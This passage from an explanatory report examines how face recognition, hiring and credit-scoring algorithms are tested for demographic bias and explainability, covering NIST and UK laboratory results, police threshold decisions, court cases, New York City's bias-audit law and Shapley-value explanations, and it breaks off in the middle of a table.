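NIST runs continuing tests of face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and its *FRTE Demographics* describes how it compares groups. To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than random pairs. To measure missed matches, it compares airport immigration photographs with good portraits. It fixes a threshold for each algorithm and publishes the error rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

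NIST measures and ranks face recognition algorithms but sets no pass mark and does not certify them. A good result is also hard to apply to a particular product. The UK's national police database, for example, uses software from the German company Cognitec. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database was running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the algorithm Cognitec had most recently submitted to NIST differed from the one in version 5.9.

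NIST published its best-known demographic study in December 2019. The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million images of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. NIST found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one tests, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces. Gaps in missed matches were much smaller. A few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

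The industry association emphasises the algorithms without a detectable gap. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on bias in AI, told the Associated Press that the study was a "comprehensive rebuttal" to claims that bias was not an issue or had been overcome. The data support both readings because the results varied so much between algorithms, so a police force needs the figures for the algorithm it uses.

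The latest summary table, dated 5 March 2025, covers 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST still reports differences between the groups for each algorithm and warns that these differences can grow in one-to-many searches. But some developers' algorithms have improved. Biometric Update reports clear gains between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions, including for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most false matches.

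Better photography can reduce only some of the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Missed matches often result from poor lighting of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin or a camera at the wrong height. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, and NIST suggests that this can happen when a developer's training images include too few people from a group.

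### Live recognition in London and Cardiff

The UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tests systems that the police use or plan to use. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports its evaluation of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. During five live deployments in the summer of 2022, volunteers walked repeatedly past the cameras. NPL later replayed the video against a list of 178,000 police custody images, enough to produce a measurable number of false matches.

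| Threshold | Correct recognitions | False positive rate, 178,000 images | Expected rate, 10,000 images | People falsely matched: Asian / Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | below 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

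At a setting of 0.56, two thirds of the people falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes, a statistically significant difference. Mansfield found no significant difference at 0.60, the software's default, and recommended that setting or higher. With adjusted face-detection settings, the system recognised 89% of volunteers at 0.60, with an expected false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000.

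The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if groups have the same results, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they are too small to matter in practice. Under this definition, a system is more likely to count as equitable in a smaller test, because a smaller test has less power to detect differences. At 0.60 with the adjusted settings, the system falsely matched seven people, none of them White. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 2%. This calculation was made after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it is a reason not to read "not significant" as "equal".

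The practical effect at a threshold of 0.60 is small, though. For a typical Metropolitan Police watchlist, Mansfield estimated a false alert rate of about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for White men.

### The national database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable custody images, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the database's Cognitec software with photographs of the same volunteers. The test included 3,914 searches for people who were not in a list of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

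| Group | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | Missed matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 narrowed the gap in false match rates between Black and White women from 57 percentage points to 10, but increased the ratio from about 5 to about 100. The change protected far more Black women from false matches, though it would look harmful to someone who compared only the ratios. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed 17% of the Black men on the list and 1% of the Asian men.

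In a retrospective search, a false match puts someone already in the database at risk, because their name may reach an investigator. That person usually has the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the submitted picture, so each group's risk also depends on whose pictures the police submit. With equal numbers of pictures from each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and Asian men's rose from 19% to 27%.

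The real database is also more than 100 times as large as the test list. At a threshold of 0.85, the overall false positive rate in the test was 0.2%. For the real database of 19 million images, the formula above gives about 19%, if the extra images are as likely to cause a false match as those in the test. The true figure could be quite different, because the real database doesn't have equal numbers from each group. But the published percentages probably understate how often a search of the full database returns the wrong person at a given threshold.

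### How the police changed the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias from the laboratory's findings in September 2024, over a year before the test results came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which its own documents say significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

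It is unclear how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, even at a threshold of 0.9, searches found about 92% of the people who were on the list. If that held in practice, most of the lost leads would have been false. But pictures from real investigations are often much worse than those used in the laboratory, and their correct matches may score too low to pass a high threshold. To find out, the police would need to check a sample of past searches to see which candidates turned out to be the right person.

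The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. In the official summary, the Home Office states that at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large.

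The Home Office relies on a trained operator and then an investigator to catch the errors. They must review each possible match and find other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test how well they do this. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned because of a false match.

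Inspectors have since found weaknesses in these human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage, summarises the police inspectorate's November report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence that needed further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

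The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors for any group. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the test used the same 401 volunteers and mostly good photographs. If errors cluster in particular people, as they did in the NeoFace test, finding no errors among 401 volunteers rules out only a problem affecting more than about 0.7% of people (3/401, by the rule of three). The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026.

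Oversight was also weak. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Until Parliament passes that law, no body has to approve an algorithm or threshold before a police force uses it.

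### What a police force controls

A laboratory result applies to the specific algorithm, threshold, image quality and list size tested. The supplier writes the algorithm, but the police set the threshold, compile the list and have considerable influence over image quality.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how watchlist size can determine whether a system is judged equitable. At a threshold of 50 on Corsight's own scale, the false positive rate for Black women was 2.67% against 180,000 images. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, the rate is about 1 in 375. College of Policing guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same software equitable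 at the same threshold. The smaller list would reduce the number of people affected by the difference between groups, but not the relative size of that difference.

At a threshold of 55, the laboratory judged the system equitable with either list because the differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. The software had produced seven false alerts, involving three people. For Black women, the estimated false-alert rate with a list of 18,000 was about 1 in 1,200, just inside the guideline, but that estimate came from a single volunteer. A force with a longer list or a lower threshold cannot rely on this result.

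Camera placement and crowds also affect accuracy. On the busiest day of the 2022 trials, NeoFace recognised people taller than 170 cm on 91% of passes and shorter people on 77%, probably because others blocked the camera's view. In the retrospective tests, photographers generally took another picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. Mansfield warned that poorer images might not give the same accuracy. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found that police had searched the national database with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

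### Bridges: the police must check for bias

In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police force's duty to check for bias. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of an earlier version of NeoFace in Cardiff, where police cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018.

British public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had relied partly on its supplier, NEC, which said it had trained the software on a diverse range of faces but kept the details confidential. The court accepted that NEC might have understandable commercial reasons for this. But the force could not delegate its legal duty to NEC, and it had neither checked for racial or sex bias itself nor obtained independent verification. The court also found that having an officer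 review each match was not enough, because people make mistakes too.

The force broke the law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. Bridges did not have to prove that it was, and the court made no finding that it was. Bridges also won because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and because the force's data protection assessment was inadequate.

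The laboratory's later studies provide the kind of independent evidence the force lacked. They do not establish what a force must do after a test finds bias, and Bridges sets no maximum for the difference between groups. The police chiefs who reversed the threshold change in 2024 had test results, so they could not claim they did not know about the bias. They would have to show that they had properly weighed the effect on the people wrongly matched. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to withstand legal scrutiny.

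### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches in 2018 from a shop where he had not been at the time. Michigan State Police had searched a database with a poor-quality still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match.

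A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft. Her identification was not independent evidence, because face recognition selects people who resemble the suspect, and a witness comparing photographs with the same video is likely to repeat the software's mistake. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

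Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but none of the software companies. Under the settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result. They also may not follow such a result with a photo line-up unless they have independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city had to train its officers and review every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

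## Hiring tools: New York City's mandatory bias audits

In the Bridges ruling, the court faulted a British police force for not checking its software for bias but did not prescribe a method. New York City prescribes one for employers in Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law allows an employer to use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. This audit is mandatory but is not certification, because the auditor reports a set of figures and does not have to decide whether the tool meets a requirement.

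### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads "substantially assists" narrowly. A tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if the tool's CV score counts for 60% of the decision and an interview for 40%, but not if those weights are reversed. The law also does not cover tools that search for people who have not yet applied.

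The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

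The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the data source, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

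Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking others.

### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, and then compares it with the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool advances 12% of men and 8% of women. The women's impact ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.67 is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination.

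The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If 100 men and 100 women applied, chance would produce a gap of at least four percentage points about 40% of the time, even if the tool treated them alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish that group's numbers.

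Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers don't use the median in practice. The choice of cut-off can change the impact ratio substantially. For example, two groups of equal size might have bell-shaped scores centred on 60, with standard deviations of 10 and 8 points. Half of each group would score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. If an employer interviewed only people who scored above 75, it would see 6.7% of the first group and 3.0% of the second, a ratio below 0.5.

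Auditors may also pool data from several employers and from different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position. Pooling can hide a disparity completely:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.70 |
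| Job B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 266 of 1,000 (26.6%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but more of them applied for the one that is easier to get, so the pooled audit shows them slightly ahead.

### What the audit does not measure

The audit does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample but would be useless to the employer. A low ratio is also hard to interpret without such a test, because the tool could be selecting on an arbitrary criterion or on a skill the job requires.

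The audits must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them. They don't have to cover age, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still produce a clean audit. Disability is also missing, and would be difficult to add because many applicants do not disclose a disability, and a single ratio would lump together a wheelchair user and a person whose stammer affects a recorded interview. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells audit software.

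The calculation excludes applicants who do not state their sex or race, and the auditor is not allowed to guess. The employer only has to publish how many applicants were excluded. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked sex or race data for some applicants, and in several audits the people excluded far outnumbered those included.

They also calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate must lie between

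s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the city's worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If the selection rate for the top group stays the same, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants are Black and that the tool rejected them, and the higher one assumes that they are all Black and that it selected them. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are extreme cases. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%.

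An auditor without enough real data can use test data, and the city sets no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the results reflected the generator rather than the hiring tool.

### Why no audit can satisfy every measure of bias

A stricter law could make auditors report more measures of bias, but a tool that makes mistakes cannot in general do equally well on all of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a single equation:

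FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

She wrote it for programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Applied to a tool that recommends applicants, the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of recommended applicants who would do it well
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects
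- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool recommends

The equation follows from counting the applicants the tool recommends. Out of N applicants, it recommends N × p × (1 − FNR) suitable ones and N × (1 − p) × FPR unsuitable ones. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives the equation.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 30% for two groups of 2,000 applicants each, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

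| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Suitable and recommended | 700 | 280 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 175 / 1,000 = 17.5% | 70 / 1,600 = 4.4% |
| Selection rate | 43.75% | 17.5% |

The tool's recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and it misses the same share of suitable applicants in each. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B, and group B's impact ratio is 0.40. To raise that ratio to 0.8 without changing the results for group A, the tool would have to recommend 700 people from group B. At most 400 of them could be suitable, so the PPV for group B would fall to 57% or less. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never recommends an unsuitable person.

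Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

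Anyone who writes a bias standard therefore has to specify the measure, the groups and the limit. An assessor cannot test whether a tool is "free from bias", and if the standard leaves the measure open, a vendor can pick one that its tool passes. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its own standards, but they could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

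A regulator can reply that it needs only the measure that fits the harm. Chouldechova herself considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Selection rates are also practical to use, because an employer knows whom it selected. It cannot properly calculate false positive or false negative rates, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

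This reply is mostly convincing. A standard can also allow some tolerance, which reduces the conflict between the measures. With base rates of 50% and 45% and the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates are 17.5% and 14.3% and the impact ratio is 0.90. Most people would probably accept both the difference in false positive rates and the impact ratio. But when base rates are far apart, the choice of measure determines who bears the errors, and the regulator should be open about that. It should also ask where the base rates come from. If "suitable" means "rated highly by past managers", biased managers could have produced the difference.

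### How many employers publish audits?

New York chose a measure of bias and required employers to publish it, but few seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

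The study cannot establish whether the roughly 95% of employers without an audit were breaking the law. Some might not use such a tool, and others might have decided that their tool carries too little weight in hiring to fall under the law. Outsiders cannot check whether the law applies to an employer, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that recruit graduates of Cornell University, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent by email.

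The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers may have held back the bad ones. In a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

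Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, and reported that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference between this result and the earlier study's could arise from counting audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit contains about 23 ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were low (nine in 386) and the low ones were scattered at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups. Neither study can show how biased the city's hiring tools are, because both depend on what employers chose to publish.

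### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city mostly waited for complaints, a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

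According to RiskTemplate's guide for companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where DCWP had found one. The Comptroller's staff had the same difficulty as the students in establishing which tools the law covers, but the gap between the two reviews suggests that the department did not look very hard for violations.

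The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may lead to changes, but the law does not add a pass mark or extend the audits to age and disability.

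Illinois has taken a more direct approach than New York City, whose law regulates audit paperwork rather than outcomes. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, explains.

### A published audit is no defence

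Local Law 144 expressly preserves the right of applicants and employees to sue. An employer that published its audit on time, with every ratio above 0.8, can still face a discrimination claim, and the audit does not bind the court. Under federal law, an applicant can challenge a practice that has a disparate impact on a protected group without proving intent. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but a New York bias audit does not examine either question. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still bring them.

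Good overall numbers do not protect an employer either. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency used a written test as the first step towards promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that this final result made up for the disparity in the test. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the law protects each person who lost the chance to compete. Applicants for one particular job could similarly challenge an employer whose pooled audit looks reassuring.

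A bad audit, on the other hand, can help people who sue the employer. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to risk the city's fine, at most $547,500 a year by their calculation, rather than publish evidence for a much larger claim. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to withhold them. Compulsory filing with the city, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would help more than a pass mark, which would not solve this problem alone.

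### Mobley v. Workday: can the vendor be liable?

The city holds employers responsible for having an audit done, and under its guidance the vendor is not responsible. Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. But the vendor built the tool and often holds the data an auditor needs. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, also places duties on the provider.

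American courts may eventually hold vendors liable under ordinary discrimination law. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) recounts. He alleges that its software screened him out of jobs at other companies. Workday was not the employer, so he needed another basis for suing it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but let him proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that when employers delegate rejecting candidates to a company's software, that company can count as their agent. She assumed Mobley's allegations were true for the purpose of the ruling, so he still has to prove them.

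In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the case's age discrimination claim. In June 2026 a ruling let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that each employer switches on and configures the features, so the court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its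 AI scored them.

Workday has a reasonable point about the differences between employers, which also make pooled audits hard to interpret. Its argument is weaker when it notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes, so the comparison reveals little without the rejection rates for each age group. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. A New York bias audit would not have provided the missing data, since it does not cover age either.

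Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether applicants can sue as a group. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether Workday is liable. If she breaks up the group, applicants could still pursue their own claims, but few could afford the experts and data needed to show whether Workday's AI had scored them and how it had treated people like them.

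## Credit scoring: can an explanation be certified?

New York's bias audits report results for groups, so a rejected applicant learns nothing about their own case. In credit, however, American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and EU law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated credit score. Neither American nor EU law requires anyone to certify these explanations. The lender or scoring company writes them, and a regulator or court usually examines them only after a complaint.

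### What American lenders must tell applicants

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific, principal reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender cannot leave out a principal reason just because it looks odd, as the age of the applicant's car might. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

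The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms, so a lender could not use a model if it could not explain the model's refusals. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew this circular, along with many others, on 12 May 2025. The Act and the commentary did not change, so lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the CFPB no longer has guidance in force on how this duty applies to complex models.

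The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, takes a similar view of the law. In November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners titled with the agency's current term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged but may make outcomes harder to explain. The framework creates no enforceable requirements. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI.

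Some states are going further. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. Another court then asked the Court of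 Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An example would be "With two fewer missed payments, you would have passed", which an American notice does not have to include.

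A company that regards some of the information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. Under this procedure, an independent body can compare the explanation with the model, much as a certifier would, but only for one complaint at a time and only if the authority has staff who can do it.

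### Three things called explainability

A credit-scoring model can be simple enough for an assessor to read its rules and recalculate any decision by hand. For example, a basic scorecard might start at 600 points, subtract 40 for each missed payment and subtract another 25 if the applicant uses more than half of their credit limit.

If a credit-scoring model is too complex to interpret directly, software can explain a single decision, for example by estimating how much each fact about the applicant moved the score. "Explainability" can also mean giving a bank documentation of what the model is for, what data went into it and where it performs badly. The EU's AI Act requires this sort of information for high-risk systems.

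An assessor can check documentation against a list fairly easily, but even good documentation contains nothing about a refused applicant's own case. A certificate of "explainability" would therefore have to specify the kind of explanation and its audience. EASA makes a similar distinction in aviation between explanations for engineers and for pilots. A computed explanation is the hardest kind to certify.

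### Shapley values

The best-known way to compute such an account comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In credit scoring, the players are the facts about the applicant. The software starts from a baseline, such as the score of a reference applicant, and replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values one at a time. It repeats this in every possible order and averages each fact's effect on the score.

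Suppose the baseline score is 0.50, and higher is better. With the applicant's income alone, the score is 0.60. With their debt alone, it is 0.30, and with both it is 0.35.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
| Debt first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.075 | −0.225 |

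The order matters because, in this model, a good income raises the score less for someone with this much debt. The two averages add up to −0.15, the difference between the baseline and the applicant's score. The lender would give debt as the reason for refusal.

With n facts there are 2^n combinations to score, about a billion for 30 facts, so software often estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

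The contributions add up for any baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum therefore does not show that the lender chose a suitable reference applicant. The sum also does not always identify the fact to put in the notice. If the software treats all credit card information as one block, the block's value does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low credit limit.

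### The baseline can change the reason

The choice of baseline matters even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose a credit score falls by two points for every $1,000 less in income and by one point for every extra percentage point of income spent on debt payments. An applicant earns $25,000 and spends 45% of it on debt payments.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt share | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt |
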